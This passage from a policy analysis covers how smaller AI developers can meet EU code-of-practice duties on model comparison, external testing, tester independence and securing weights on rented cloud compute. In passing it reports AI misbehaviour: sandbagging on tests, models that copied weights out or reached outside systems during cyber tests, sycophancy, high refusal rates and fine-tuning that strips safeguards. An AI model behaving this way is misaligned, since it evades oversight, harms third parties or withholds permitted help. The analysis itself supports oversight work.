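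It is also unclear whether the reference model must itself be a systemic-risk model. The code's glossary generally defines "model" to mean one with systemic risk, but another entry includes safe reference models in a group that may be "with or without systemic risk". A developer whose model scored no higher than some ordinary model below the compute threshold would do better to ask the Commission to accept that its model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agreed, the developer would be free of all the duties in Article 55, not just a few.

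### How large is a negligible margin of error?

Imagine a virology test with 500 questions, on which both models score about 41%. With a different set of 500 similar questions, each score would have come out slightly differently. The standard error measures how large this variation typically is:

standard error = √(0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

Both scores vary, so the difference between them varies more:

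standard error of the difference = √(2.2² + 2.2²) ≈ 3.1 points

95% margin = 1.96 × 3.1 ≈ 6 points

Two models with identical scores could therefore differ in real ability by up to about 6 points in either direction. To reduce the margin to 1 point, each model would have to answer about 18,600 questions, if each model's set of questions were drawn independently of the other's. If an expert needed an hour to write and check each question, one set would take about ten years of full-time work.

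The developer can compare the two models more precisely by giving both the same questions, because some of the random variation then cancels out. The precision depends partly on how often one model is right and the other wrong. The table is based on the assumption that this happens on 20% of the questions.

| Questions answered by each model | 95% margin, separate questions | 95% margin, same questions |
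|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 8.8 points |
| 500 | 6.1 points | 3.9 points |
| 2,000 | 3.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 18,600 | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |

To use the last column, the developer needs the reference model's answer to each question, not just a published total. Another reason open-weight models are easier to use is that the developer can generate these answers itself.

The code does not define "negligible". If it meant no tolerance for a higher score, almost no developer would qualify. An equally capable model would score higher than the reference by chance about half the time on each test, so it would pass all five of five unrelated tests only about once in 32 attempts.

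A rule that counted any difference within the statistical margin as equality would be far too loose. A model that was truly 6 points better would pass the 500-question test about half the time. A developer could also make the test easier to pass by asking fewer questions. With separate sets of 100 questions, it could call a 13-point increase negligible.

That reading also conflicts with the rest of the code. The developer must widen its safety margin to allow for measurement error, so uncertainty should count against the developer. The code also lists large enough samples and measures of statistical power (the chance that a test will detect a real difference) as ways to show that an evaluation is sound.

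A more sensible approach is to decide before testing how large an increase would be harmless, then show that the real difference is very unlikely to exceed it. Medical researchers use a similar method to show that a new drug is not materially worse than an old one. If the developer set the limit at 3 percentage points and gave each model different questions, its model would have to score about 38% or lower against the reference model's 41%. If both models answered the same questions, about 40% would be enough.

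The limit is a judgement, because there is no standard way to convert three points on a virology test into a probability of harm. The developer's specialist would have to explain why three points make no material difference to an attacker. The statistics also do not help if the test is poor. For example, two models can have the same score on written questions even though only one can order materials, use laboratory software and correct its own mistakes.

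### Models that another company has modified

A downstream modifier seems well placed to use the comparison because it starts from someone else's model and often has the weights. But it needs similarly safe status only if the law treats it as the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider when its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third compute test is an indicator of such a change. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

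A company that modifies a model may not know how much compute was used to train the original. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold. For a systemic-risk model, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta published its figure for Llama 3.1 405B, so a company modifying that model may use nearly four times the fixed threshold before it becomes a provider. A laboratory that keeps its training compute secret can therefore leave its customers with a lower threshold.

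A company that becomes a provider by modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties for the resulting model, whereas its transparency and copyright duties cover only its own change. The safety duties are broader because, in the Commission's view, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The new provider may still reuse earlier assessments that remain appropriate, if it can get them, but it must justify relying on them.

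This makes the comparison least useful to the modifiers that need it. A company that uses more than a third of the original compute usually wants a more capable model, and if it succeeds, the higher scores will probably disqualify the model. A company that trains on a small collection of legal documents could pass the comparison easily, but it normally has no systemic-risk duties to reduce. A company that trained heavily on Finnish and Estonian text might be an exception if the model's scores barely rose.

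Small modifications can still be dangerous. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that a modifier can increase risk by improving a model's abilities or by weakening its safeguards, and may do either by accident. It cites a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety unintentionally, and other work in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models. Those models are now old, so the results are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is in current models.

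A benchmark of dangerous knowledge can miss this kind of damage. Suppose an original model refuses 95 out of 100 requests for help with an attack, and a fine-tuned version refuses only 60. Both could score 41% on the virology test, because the fine-tuning made the model refuse less often without changing its knowledge of virology. A modifier that uses the original as its reference should therefore test the refusals again, including against attempts to get around them. The comparison mentions only "known" differences, but a company can't avoid the problem by not testing, because the code separately requires developers to check whether their protections work.

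### Comparisons in company frameworks

Companies can also write comparisons with other models into their own safety frameworks. METR's *pre frontier safety framework* includes wording for a company whose models are well behind the leading ones. The company would consider its model safe to develop and release, at least with respect to catastrophic risk, if several conditions held. One is that the model scores substantially lower on low-cost benchmarks than both human experts and the frontier models of a specified date, such as early 2024.

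This comparison is easier for a smaller developer than the code's, because it relies on a wide gap in scores, while the code requires detailed knowledge of the reference model. It would not qualify a model as "similarly safe" under the code, but a company could use it to decide how much testing a model needs during development. The example company's models are probably now too capable for the early-2024 baseline. The company could choose a later baseline, but would then have to explain why models from that date were safe.

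METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 frameworks and shows that large companies choose their baselines in very different ways. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the answer may depend on what other models can already do. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, sets thresholds where a system's abilities require stronger safeguards. Its biological threshold covers a model that could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon.

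The choice of baseline matters most after somebody releases a dangerous model. If that model already gives novices serious help with a pathogen, a second company could argue that its own equally dangerous model enables nothing new. Measured against the tools of 2021, the second model is as dangerous as the first. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the whole industry over time. Their scores for the same 12 companies' frameworks also give a reason to be careful about relying on another company's judgement. Against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the median score was 18%, and no framework reached 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate.

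The EU code offers some protection, because a model with unacceptable risks cannot serve as a reference. But standards could still slip gradually, because the code allows minor increases in ability and does not clearly prevent a similarly safe model from becoming the reference for the next one. If each of five successive models scored 2 points higher than its reference, the last would score 10 points higher than the model originally assessed in full. A developer can prevent this by comparing every new model with that original, and by setting a score in its framework above which it will carry out a full assessment.

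## Can a larger provider test the smaller developer's model?

A developer without a suitable reference model needs a full set of tests, including tests by outsiders. A larger provider could supply most of the people, computing power and tests required, because it already employs specialists, runs large clusters and has built tests for its own models. But it may also be the developer's competitor, cloud supplier or shareholder. These relationships affect how far anyone can trust its results and how much the developer should let it see.

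### What adequate testing takes

Besides qualified people, background information about the model and typically at least 20 business days, the EU code expects testers to have several other things, as appropriate to the risk. Its third appendix, which Zacherl reproduces, mentions:

- the version of the model with the fewest safety protections, such as a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, even a harmful one;
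- the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and sometimes its internal calculations;
- enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats;
- engineers who can find the software faults and refusals that make a score too low.

Testers have to elicit at least the capabilities that a realistic attacker could. If the developer's risk scenario includes a criminal group that fine-tunes the model and connects it to other software, the testers must do both too. They must also test the model the way customers will use it. If the developer plans to sell a coding agent, testing only a chatbot isn't enough, so the developer has to tell the testers about the agent before announcing it publicly.

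Buying a standard set of questions is not enough, because the code calls for some open-ended testing, to find behaviour nobody thought to look for, and for attacks on the model's safety protections. Testers must also reduce the chance of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly when it recognises a test.

Large laboratories have often given outside testers much less time than the code suggests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. With three weeks or less, testers can often find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. If testing takes longer, though, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different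 version from the one tested. To avoid this, the example company would have to leave its model largely unchanged for a month.

### A budget for the example company

Evaluators seldom publish their prices, so I have to budget from assumptions. I assume that the example company tests for the four risks every signatory must assess, that its own specialists cost $1,500 a day and outside ones $2,500, and that chips still cost $2 an hour. The model needs two operations per weight, or 4 × 10^11 operations, to process a token. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models, so I assume a tenth of the earlier speed, or 4 × 10^13 operations a second.

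Question-and-answer tests are cheap to run. If the model answers 2,000 biology questions ten times each and uses 5,000 tokens per answer, the chip time costs about $560. Agent tests, in which the model works through a long task with software tools, cost far more. Most tests of hacking ability are now of this kind. With 200 tasks, ten attempts at each and five set-ups (with different tools or safeguards, for example), the model makes 10,000 attempts. At 2 million tokens per attempt, the calculation is:

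10,000 × 2 million tokens × 4 × 10^11 operations = 8 × 10^21 FLOP ≈ 56,000 chip-hours ≈ $110,000

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The company's evaluation staff | 3 people for 40 days on each of 4 risks | $720,000 |
| Engineers | 2 people for 60 days, to build and repair test environments | $180,000 |
| Compute for the company's tests | 10,000 agent attempts; the questions add very little | $110,000 |
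| Fine-tuning to bring out abilities | 20 runs on 1 billion tokens each | $35,000 |
| Independent external evaluators | 3 people for 20 days on each of 4 risks | $600,000 |
| Compute for the external tests | 5,000 agent attempts | $55,000 |
| Total | | $1.7 million |

The total is about 6% of what the company spent on training. Almost nine-tenths of it pays for people, so free compute would save only about $200,000. Free compute could save more if the tasks were longer, since using ten times as many tokens per attempt would raise the total to about $3.2 million. The budget leaves out uplift studies, in which volunteers attempt a task with and without the model's help, and any retesting after the company has added protections.

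### Lending tools, running tests or reviewing the method

A larger provider could lend its tools and computers, run the tests itself, or review how the developer ran them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes similar functions for outside assessors, who may add to a developer's resources, apply their own methods, or confirm that the developer's work was sound.

If the provider only lends its tools, the developer's staff still run the tests, so the work should count as the internal evaluation that the code requires. Ready-made tests and environments might save the example company half of its specialists' time and all of its engineers' time, worth $540,000. That is an upper limit, because somebody must adapt the tests to the company's product. The provider may also refuse to share its best tests, because a test loses its value once its questions get into a model's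 training data, and some questions about pathogens are dangerous in themselves.

The provider avoids both problems by running the tests itself. This also saves the developer the most work and would add to the small supply of testers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

A larger provider can review the smaller developer's test plans with fewer resources than it would need to run the tests itself. The reviewer might ask whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. Such advice is most useful while the developer can still change the test. But a reviewer who only reads the plans will miss software faults that appear when the tests run, so the developer could ask the provider to repeat the few tests whose results were surprising or close to a threshold.

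Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI had outside assessors review its test of whether an attacker could fine-tune them to reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological or cyber risk. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company did the fine-tuning itself and then spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with the assessors. Some of their recommendations changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting the others. It did not ask the assessors to run the experiments because few organisations outside the major laboratories have the necessary infrastructure and expertise.

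That explanation is plausible, although it suited OpenAI, since a review left OpenAI in control of the experiments. A smaller developer that plans to release its model's weights needs the same kind of experiment. The example company has already trained a large model, so it could probably manage the fine-tuning. Using 1% as much compute as it used for training would cost about $280,000. It is more likely to lack biologists, specialised data and experience with these experiments, which a larger provider could supply.

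However, a review alone probably doesn't satisfy the code's requirement for external evaluation, because the appendix says outside evaluators must "conduct model evaluations". A developer that copied the gpt-oss arrangement would still need an outsider to run some tests.

### Can a larger provider count as independent?

The code's glossary says an independent external evaluator has "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" or on its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also be free from the signatory's control in reaching its conclusions. The definition does not cover a developer's dependence on its evaluator.

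The table applies this wording to several kinds of tester. The answers are interpretations, and the AI Office could take a stricter view.

| Tester | Dependence on the developer | Can it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Competing laboratory that charges a fixed fee | Negligible, because the fee is a tiny part of its revenue | Probably |
| Cloud company that rents chips to the developer | Small, unless the developer is a major customer | Probably |
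| Laboratory that owns 30% of the developer | Its stake gains value if the model sells well | Doubtful |
| Company in the same corporate group | Shared finances or management | Probably not |
| Small testing firm that earns most of its income from the developer | It might not survive the loss of the contract | Probably not |

A giant competitor can therefore qualify more easily than a small firm that only does safety testing. This makes some sense, because a company with billions in revenue doesn't need to please a client that pays it $600,000. But a competitor could exaggerate a risk to delay a rival's release, while a cloud company that expects to host the finished model has an interest in seeing it released. The developer can reduce both problems by agreeing on the tests and scoring rules before anyone sees a result.

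The most difficult case is a large laboratory that has invested in the developer. A minority stake may be too small to make the laboratory financially dependent on the developer in any ordinary sense, but the laboratory would still profit from a favourable result. If it also had a seat on the developer's board, it would help make the decision that its tests were supposed to inform. A developer in this position should find another external evaluator and use the investor's staff for internal testing.

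*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which advises the state's governor, distinguishes first-party evaluation by the developer, second-party evaluation by its contractors and third-party evaluation by outsiders. It argues that third-party evaluation benefits from a lack of commercial and contractual ties to developers, and that it can draw on thousands of willing people with varied backgrounds, far more than any contractor employs. Under this classification, a larger provider working for a fee would be a second party, even if it qualified as independent under the EU code.

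The Californian standard gives the public more reason to trust a result, but it would be hard to apply to unreleased models. Somebody has to pay for weeks of specialist work, and the developer needs a contract to protect its secrets. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that auditors need confidential access and propose safeguards for their independence. These include compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

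A smaller developer might adapt the terms OpenAI sets for its own assessors. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, and the payment never depends on the result. It also reviews and approves anything they publish, and its contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A smaller developer has good reason to protect unreleased information, but it should expressly allow its testers to send their full report to the AI Office, so that it can't use a confidentiality clause to hide an unwelcome finding.

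The same provider should not do both the internal and external testing. If its staff designed the company's biology test and then returned as outside evaluators, they would be checking their own work and probably repeat any mistake. The example company could borrow one laboratory's tools for its internal tests and hire someone else for the external ones.

If a developer finds no suitable external evaluators, the code lets it proceed without them. It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a good deal to small companies while qualified testers are scarce. A company that rejected a willing and qualified competitor would find the exception harder to use, although it might reasonably object if the competitor wouldn't agree to protect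 its secrets.

### How much should a competitor see?

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside testers:

- AL1, or black-box access: testers can question the model and read its answers, but they get little information about how it works.
- AL2, or grey-box access: testers can also fine-tune the model, see some of its internal calculations and read a substantial account of its safeguards and earlier tests.
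- AL3, or white-box access: testers can examine and alter the model's internal workings and have comprehensive information about its training and protections.

They suggest that AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a significant jump in ability and AL3 a more dramatic one. They think these levels correspond to what the code calls best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. The example company's first systemic-risk model would probably need AL2, because testers who can only ask the model questions can easily miss an ability that a little fine-tuning would reveal.

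The labels are not yet precise enough to use alone in a contract. Charnock and colleagues include the model's unedited chain of thought in black-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study supported by Google, uses the same three levels but puts the unedited chain of thought in AL2. A developer and its tester should therefore list each item of access separately in the contract.

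Deeper access improves the tests but gives the tester more to steal or leak. Hurel and colleagues identify seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the work ends. Even grey-box access can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Charnock and colleagues also warn that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

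A leading laboratory usually has little reason to copy a weaker model's weights. It would be more interested in how the example company got such good results for $28 million, when the company plans to release the model, and which customers it hopes to win. Testers need some information about the product and about dangerous material in the training data, but they rarely need the full training recipe. The developer could therefore give testers deep access to the model while sharing much less about how it was made.

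The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and give testers access to fine-tuning and some internal measurements through a controlled interface, or invite them to work on site. A secure enclave, which lets several parties compute on data without revealing it to one another, could offer stronger protection. But Charnock and colleagues note that such tools need to become more efficient, and enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

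The contract matters as much as the technology. The code forbids signatories to train their models on an outside evaluator's test runs without permission. It has no matching rule for an evaluator that builds models itself, though external evaluators must agree to protect confidential information. A developer that hires a competitor should add at least these terms:

- The competitor may not use the model's outputs for training or product planning.
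- Its testers may not work on competing products during the tests or for an agreed period afterwards.
- Their accounts expire automatically, and both companies keep a log of what the testers opened.

Someone at the developer has to enforce these terms, and in a company of 60 people that may well be the specialist who is also supposed to read the test results.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

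In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, the best-known example of competitors testing each other. Each company relaxed some external safeguards so that the tests would work. They mainly looked for bad behaviour, such as deception or willingness to help with misuse, and published their findings in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 reasoning model behaved as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse, and most of the models tested sometimes agreed with users too readily. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed their standing instructions well when users tried to override them, but were less good at resisting some other attempts to get round their safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70%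 of the questions.

The exercise shows that competitors can test each other's models and publish unflattering results. But the companies had similar standing and each was testing the other's models, so both had a reason to be fair. A smaller developer has little to offer in return and less power to object to an unfair report. The exercise also avoided the most sensitive steps, because the companies tested released models through an interface, without sharing weights. It is therefore weak evidence that a competitor can safely test an unreleased model.

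Each company also knew its own models better than the other's, which made exact comparisons difficult. A larger provider will have the same problem with a smaller developer's model. Tools and prompts that work well with its own model may not suit the developer's, and the resulting score would be too low. The developer's engineers should help with the set-up, even when the provider runs the tests.

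### One contractor and four clients

Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv with about 45 employees, tests AI models for several large laboratories. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes tests lasting days or weeks, in which a model tries to attack practice targets in an environment meant to be isolated. In 2026 some of these environments were connected to the internet by mistake, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the systems of outside organisations.

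The news came out over seven weeks:

- On 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a separate breach, Anthropic began reviewing its test records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It identified three incidents the next day, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations affected.
- On 30 July Anthropic told the public. It had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, as Fortune (2026) reported.
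- On 4 August OpenAI attributed its own case to a faulty configuration at Irregular, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*. Meta confirmed a case the same week and said that it had learned of it from Irregular.
- On 18 September Google's case became public. Irregular then confirmed that all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers concerned in late July, according to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

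Irregular ran the environment, so isolating it was primarily Irregular's job. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Anthropic described a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. But the laboratories' choices also mattered. Anthropic ran its models without its usual monitoring and filters against misuse. This is common in such tests, and it makes isolation more important. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone at the company noticed. The company later said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

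The case supports NIST's warning about common controls. One fault affected all four laboratories, even though they compete with one another and had hired an outside specialist. The same could happen to ten small companies if a larger provider tested their models in one environment.

Sharing a contractor also had a benefit, because Anthropic's discovery led to warnings for other clients. Meta learned of its case from the contractor. A company of 60 people would probably also depend on the contractor to be frank, since it could hardly review 141,000 test runs itself. In early August, Irregular would not tell Martin whether the problem had affected other clients. Its report of 14 August did not give the total number of tests in which a model had attacked a real system, according to The Blaze (2026).

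Choosing a bigger or more official tester gives a developer only limited protection against this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Changing testers is also hard, because few other firms can do the work Irregular does. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would keep working with Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*.

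A smaller developer can still protect itself through the contract and a few checks. Before each cyber test, someone from each company should confirm that the environment is isolated, and the contract should name the person who watches outgoing traffic and can stop the test at any hour. The contract should also require the tester to warn the developer within a day of finding a fault that may affect it, even if the fault first appeared in another client's test. The tester can do this without naming the other client.

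## Can rented compute meet the security duties?

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans, and can train away its refusals in private. Stealing the weights may also cost much less than training the model. The example company spent $28 million on its training run, while under the EU code, developers should prepare for thieves who spend up to EUR 1 million.

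Under Commitment 6, a developer must keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It first sets a "Security Goal" specifying the attackers it intends to keep out. The baseline attacker in the code's glossary, which Zacherl reproduces, is a group without state backing, roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months. The group starts with major cyberattack infrastructure but no access to the target.

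The goal must also cover insiders, such as an angry researcher, a spy who gets hired or a model that copies its own weights to another computer. It must also cover any other attackers the developer expects, such as a foreign intelligence service.

A company of 60 people would struggle to keep out ten full-time professionals on its own. But it already rents its chips, so the cloud company that runs them (its host) could provide part of the defence. The code leaves room for this, because a developer may replace a listed safeguard with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change in its model report.

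### Which developers are exempt

Many smaller developers may not need to meet these objectives, because the code exempts models less capable than one that anyone can download. The wording sets no benchmark or margin, though, and few models are worse than another at everything. Suppose one open-weight model scores 60% on hacking tests and 40% on virology, a second scores 40% and 60%, and the developer's model scores 50% on both. Neither open-weight model is better at both subjects, and the code requires a single superior model, so this developer should not claim the exemption.

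The comparison applies to one version of a model at a time, so a company could be exempt for the version it sells but not for a stronger one it is still testing.

The number of exempt developers depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, a gap that varies by benchmark and changes with each major release. If the gap were six months, the exemption would cover every closed model more than six months behind the leaders. Few companies without frontier-scale compute get closer than that, so most smaller developers, including the example company, would probably be exempt. If the gap widened to a year, noticeably more of them would have to protect their weights to the code's standard.

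A developer loses the exemption when its model overtakes the best open-weight model, which can happen partway through a training run. Because the Security Goal must take expected capabilities into account, a developer that hopes to overtake that model should arrange its security before the run begins. If someone later releases a better open-weight model, the developer's model becomes exempt again.

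Even an exempt company has reasons to protect its weights. Article 55 still requires adequate cybersecurity, the code separately requires companies to report a theft, and investors would not want to lose the model they paid for.

### Dividing the objectives between host and developer

The code's fourth appendix lists 25 security objectives, most with specific safeguards. The table groups similar objectives and shows how the developer and the provider would probably divide the work on a rented cluster.

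| Objective | Host's part | Developer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Keep intruders off the networks | Protect the data centre's network | Protect the office network and require strong logins |
| Prevent phishing, infected devices and attacks on outdated software | Protect its own staff and update the underlying machines | Filter email, restrict USB sticks and update its own software |
| Know where every copy of the weights is | List the copies and backups in its cloud | Keep the full register, including copies held elsewhere |
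| Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Supply access controls and alerts | Set the rules and respond to the alerts |
| Encrypt stored and moving weights, and decrypt them only into temporary memory | Supply encryption and secure hardware for the keys | Switch it on, control the keys and never save a decrypted copy |
| Protect weights while the model runs | Supply chips with confidential computing | Check the chips before releasing a key |
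| Keep unauthorised people away from the machines | Guard and inspect the data centre | Protect any office where staff handle weights |
| Limit the people and programs with access | Enforce the limits and restrict its own staff | Decide who and what needs access |
| Harden the software that can reach the weights | Review its management software and cap outgoing traffic | Review its own code and limit the model's output rate |
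| Vet staff, train them and test their integrity | Do this for its own staff | Do this for its employees and contractors |
| Stop the model from copying itself out | Supply isolated virtual machines | Configure them and decide what the model can reach |
| Detect tampering with training data | Keep storage logs | Check the data |
| Test the defences through outside reviews, mock attacks and rewards for reporting flaws | Test the shared platform and pass on the results | Test its own accounts, code and settings |
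| Receive warnings, detect intruders and respond | Watch the platform | Watch its own accounts and devices |

The host's share costs more. If each chip cost $30,000, the 6,000 chips in the example company's cluster would cost $180 million, not counting a guarded building. But the developer has tasks in every row, and many of them require attention more than money. For instance, the developer has to keep track of copies of the weights, because the host can't know that an engineer copied them to a workstation last month or that the developer sent a copy to an outside evaluator.

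A developer and its host can together slow the theft of model weights by limiting outgoing traffic. A model with 200 billion weights takes up 400 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and an intruder could copy it in under an hour over a connection of one gigabit a second. A model that writes 10,000 tokens a second sends out only about 40 kilobytes of text a second, so the host could cap its outgoing traffic at 100 kilobytes a second without affecting customers. Copying the weights would then take about 46 days. An intruder who accepted a slightly worse copy could compress the weights to a quarter of their size and finish in about 12 days.

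The host can enforce this cap even after an intruder has taken over the developer's servers, unless the intruder also has a login that can change the cap. But the cap only slows the intruder down, so someone at the developer or the host still has to notice that a server has been sending data at its maximum rate for a week.

### How confidential computing works

Ordinary encryption protects model weights while they are stored on a disk or sent across a network. But a computer has to decrypt the weights into memory to run the model, and anyone who controls the machine, including the host when the compute is rented, may be able to read them there.

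Confidential computing reduces this risk. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and keeps other software on the machine from reading what is inside, even the software that the host uses to manage the machine. The developer also needs proof that it is dealing with a real protected area and not a program imitating one. It gets this from remote attestation:

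1. The developer sends the host its encrypted weights and the program that will run the model.
2. The chip loads the program into the protected area and calculates a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key tied to the hardware, which the manufacturer can vouch for.
4. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expected.
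5. If both are correct, the developer sends the decryption key directly to the protected area.

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is secure. If the developer's own code has a flaw that lets users download files, the fingerprint will still match and the weights will still leak. Confidential computing also does little to protect the weights from an employee with a valid login.

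The developer must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have bypassed some of these protections by measuring tiny differences in timing or by attaching equipment to a machine's memory. Attaching equipment requires physical access, so the developer still depends on the host's guards and on the honesty of the technicians they let in.

A model is harder to protect during training than in ordinary use. Thousands of chips exchange data constantly during a training run, so the developer would need to protect every chip and the links between them. The code calls for confidential computing only "as appropriate", so a developer could probably train without it by explaining why and relying on stricter limits on staff. The developer would have a weaker case for omitting it once the finished model ran on a few machines.

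### What cloud companies promise

Of the hosts compared here, Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes the firmest promise about its own staff. In its May 2026 service terms, AWS states that its personnel have no technical means of reading or copying customers' content on servers that use its Nitro System, the hardware and software that separate customers from the people who run the machines. According to AWS's documentation, even the most senior operators can use only a limited set of logged maintenance commands. AWS has also published a review of such claims by NCC Group, an outside security firm, and describes the review on its blog.

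This clause is more useful than a general promise to be careful, but it covers only Nitro servers and the encrypted disks attached to them, not a backup in a different storage service. Customers also waive any right of physical access to the servers, so a developer has to rely on the host to carry out the regular data centre inspections that the code calls for, and should ask for evidence of them.

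AWS commits to less in its main contract, the customer agreement of June 2026. It agrees to use "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content, but does not warrant that the content will be secure. Customers must configure the services properly and, unless AWS has breached the agreement, are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, including anything an intruder does.

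Microsoft's guide to responsibility for AI lists "weights and biases" among the things that need safeguarding on an AI platform. That mainly helps customers who use a ready-made AI service. An organisation that builds its own model on rented Azure machines manages the model's security itself, according to a Microsoft e-book. Whatever service they buy, customers remain responsible for their data, devices, accounts and access management.

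CoreWeave, which rents out chips for AI work, leaves even more to its customers. Under its *Shared Responsibility Model*, CoreWeave runs the infrastructure and customers look after what they put on it. Its staff do not protect the data in customers' storage. CoreWeave says it accesses that data "only as needed for critical operations", and that only authorised staff may touch the infrastructure, with access that depends on their role. These rules are sensible, but they are weaker than a system that prevents staff from looking at the data. A developer using such a host should encrypt its weights with keys that the host doesn't hold.

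Hosts also expect customers to understand how security work is divided. Google Cloud acknowledges that this takes in-depth knowledge of each service a customer uses, which is a lot to ask of a company with one or two security staff. Responsibilities may be divided further when a host runs its service on another company's design. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, written for clouds run by its partners, makes the operator responsible for the buildings and the underlying system, and the tenant responsible for its own software and legal compliance.

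Standard terms therefore won't cover the developer's half of the table, and most of the promises above concern content or data in general, though weights presumably count as both. A developer whose model isn't exempt should ask the host to confirm in writing, with evidence, that its defences could withstand the code's baseline attacker. A security certificate may show that a host follows good procedures without showing that its defences meet that standard.

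A host that builds its own models also competes with the developers it hosts. AWS promises not to use customers' content, or usage data tied to their accounts, to compete with them. But file labels, access rules and similar administrative details do not count as content. AWS advises customers to keep confidential information out of these details, so the example company shouldn't name a storage folder after an unannounced product.

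### Many developers' weights in one place

A large host can pay for round-the-clock guards and security staff and spread the cost over thousands of customers. Microsoft argues that organisations running their own machines often leave security work undone because they lack the resources. Microsoft has an interest in this argument because it sells hosting, but the argument is probably right for a company of 60. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the code recommends as guidance, the research organisation RAND warned that if AI systems improve rapidly, sufficient security will require much larger investments, made early.

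The drawback is that one break-in at a host could expose many developers. Suppose that each year, ten developers running their own machines would each have a 5% chance of losing their weights, while a shared host would have a 1% chance of a breach that exposes all ten. These figures are invented, and the case of separate machines assumes that the thefts are independent.

| | Ten separate sites | One shared host |
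|---|---|---|
| Average number of models stolen per year | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of losing at least one | 40% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all ten | About 1 in 10 trillion | 1% |

The host is much safer on average, but it makes the worst outcome far more likely. Its advantage would be smaller in practice because thieves could still get in through each developer's own accounts. If that added a 2% chance of theft per developer each year, the average would rise to about 0.3 stolen models a year, still below the 0.5 for separate sites.

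The 1% could also be too low. An attacker who would spend EUR 1 million to steal one model might spend EUR 10 million to steal ten from the same host. If another customer of that host has a frontier model, foreign intelligence services may attack the host to get it, and could steal the example company's weights in the same operation. The company should allow for this in its Security Goal, even if no intelligence service would have targeted the company on its own.

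Separate encryption keys make mass theft harder. If each developer holds its own key and releases it only after attestation, an intruder in the host's management system gets ten sets of encrypted files. The remaining danger is a flaw in shared chips or software, which could defeat all ten developers' protections at once.

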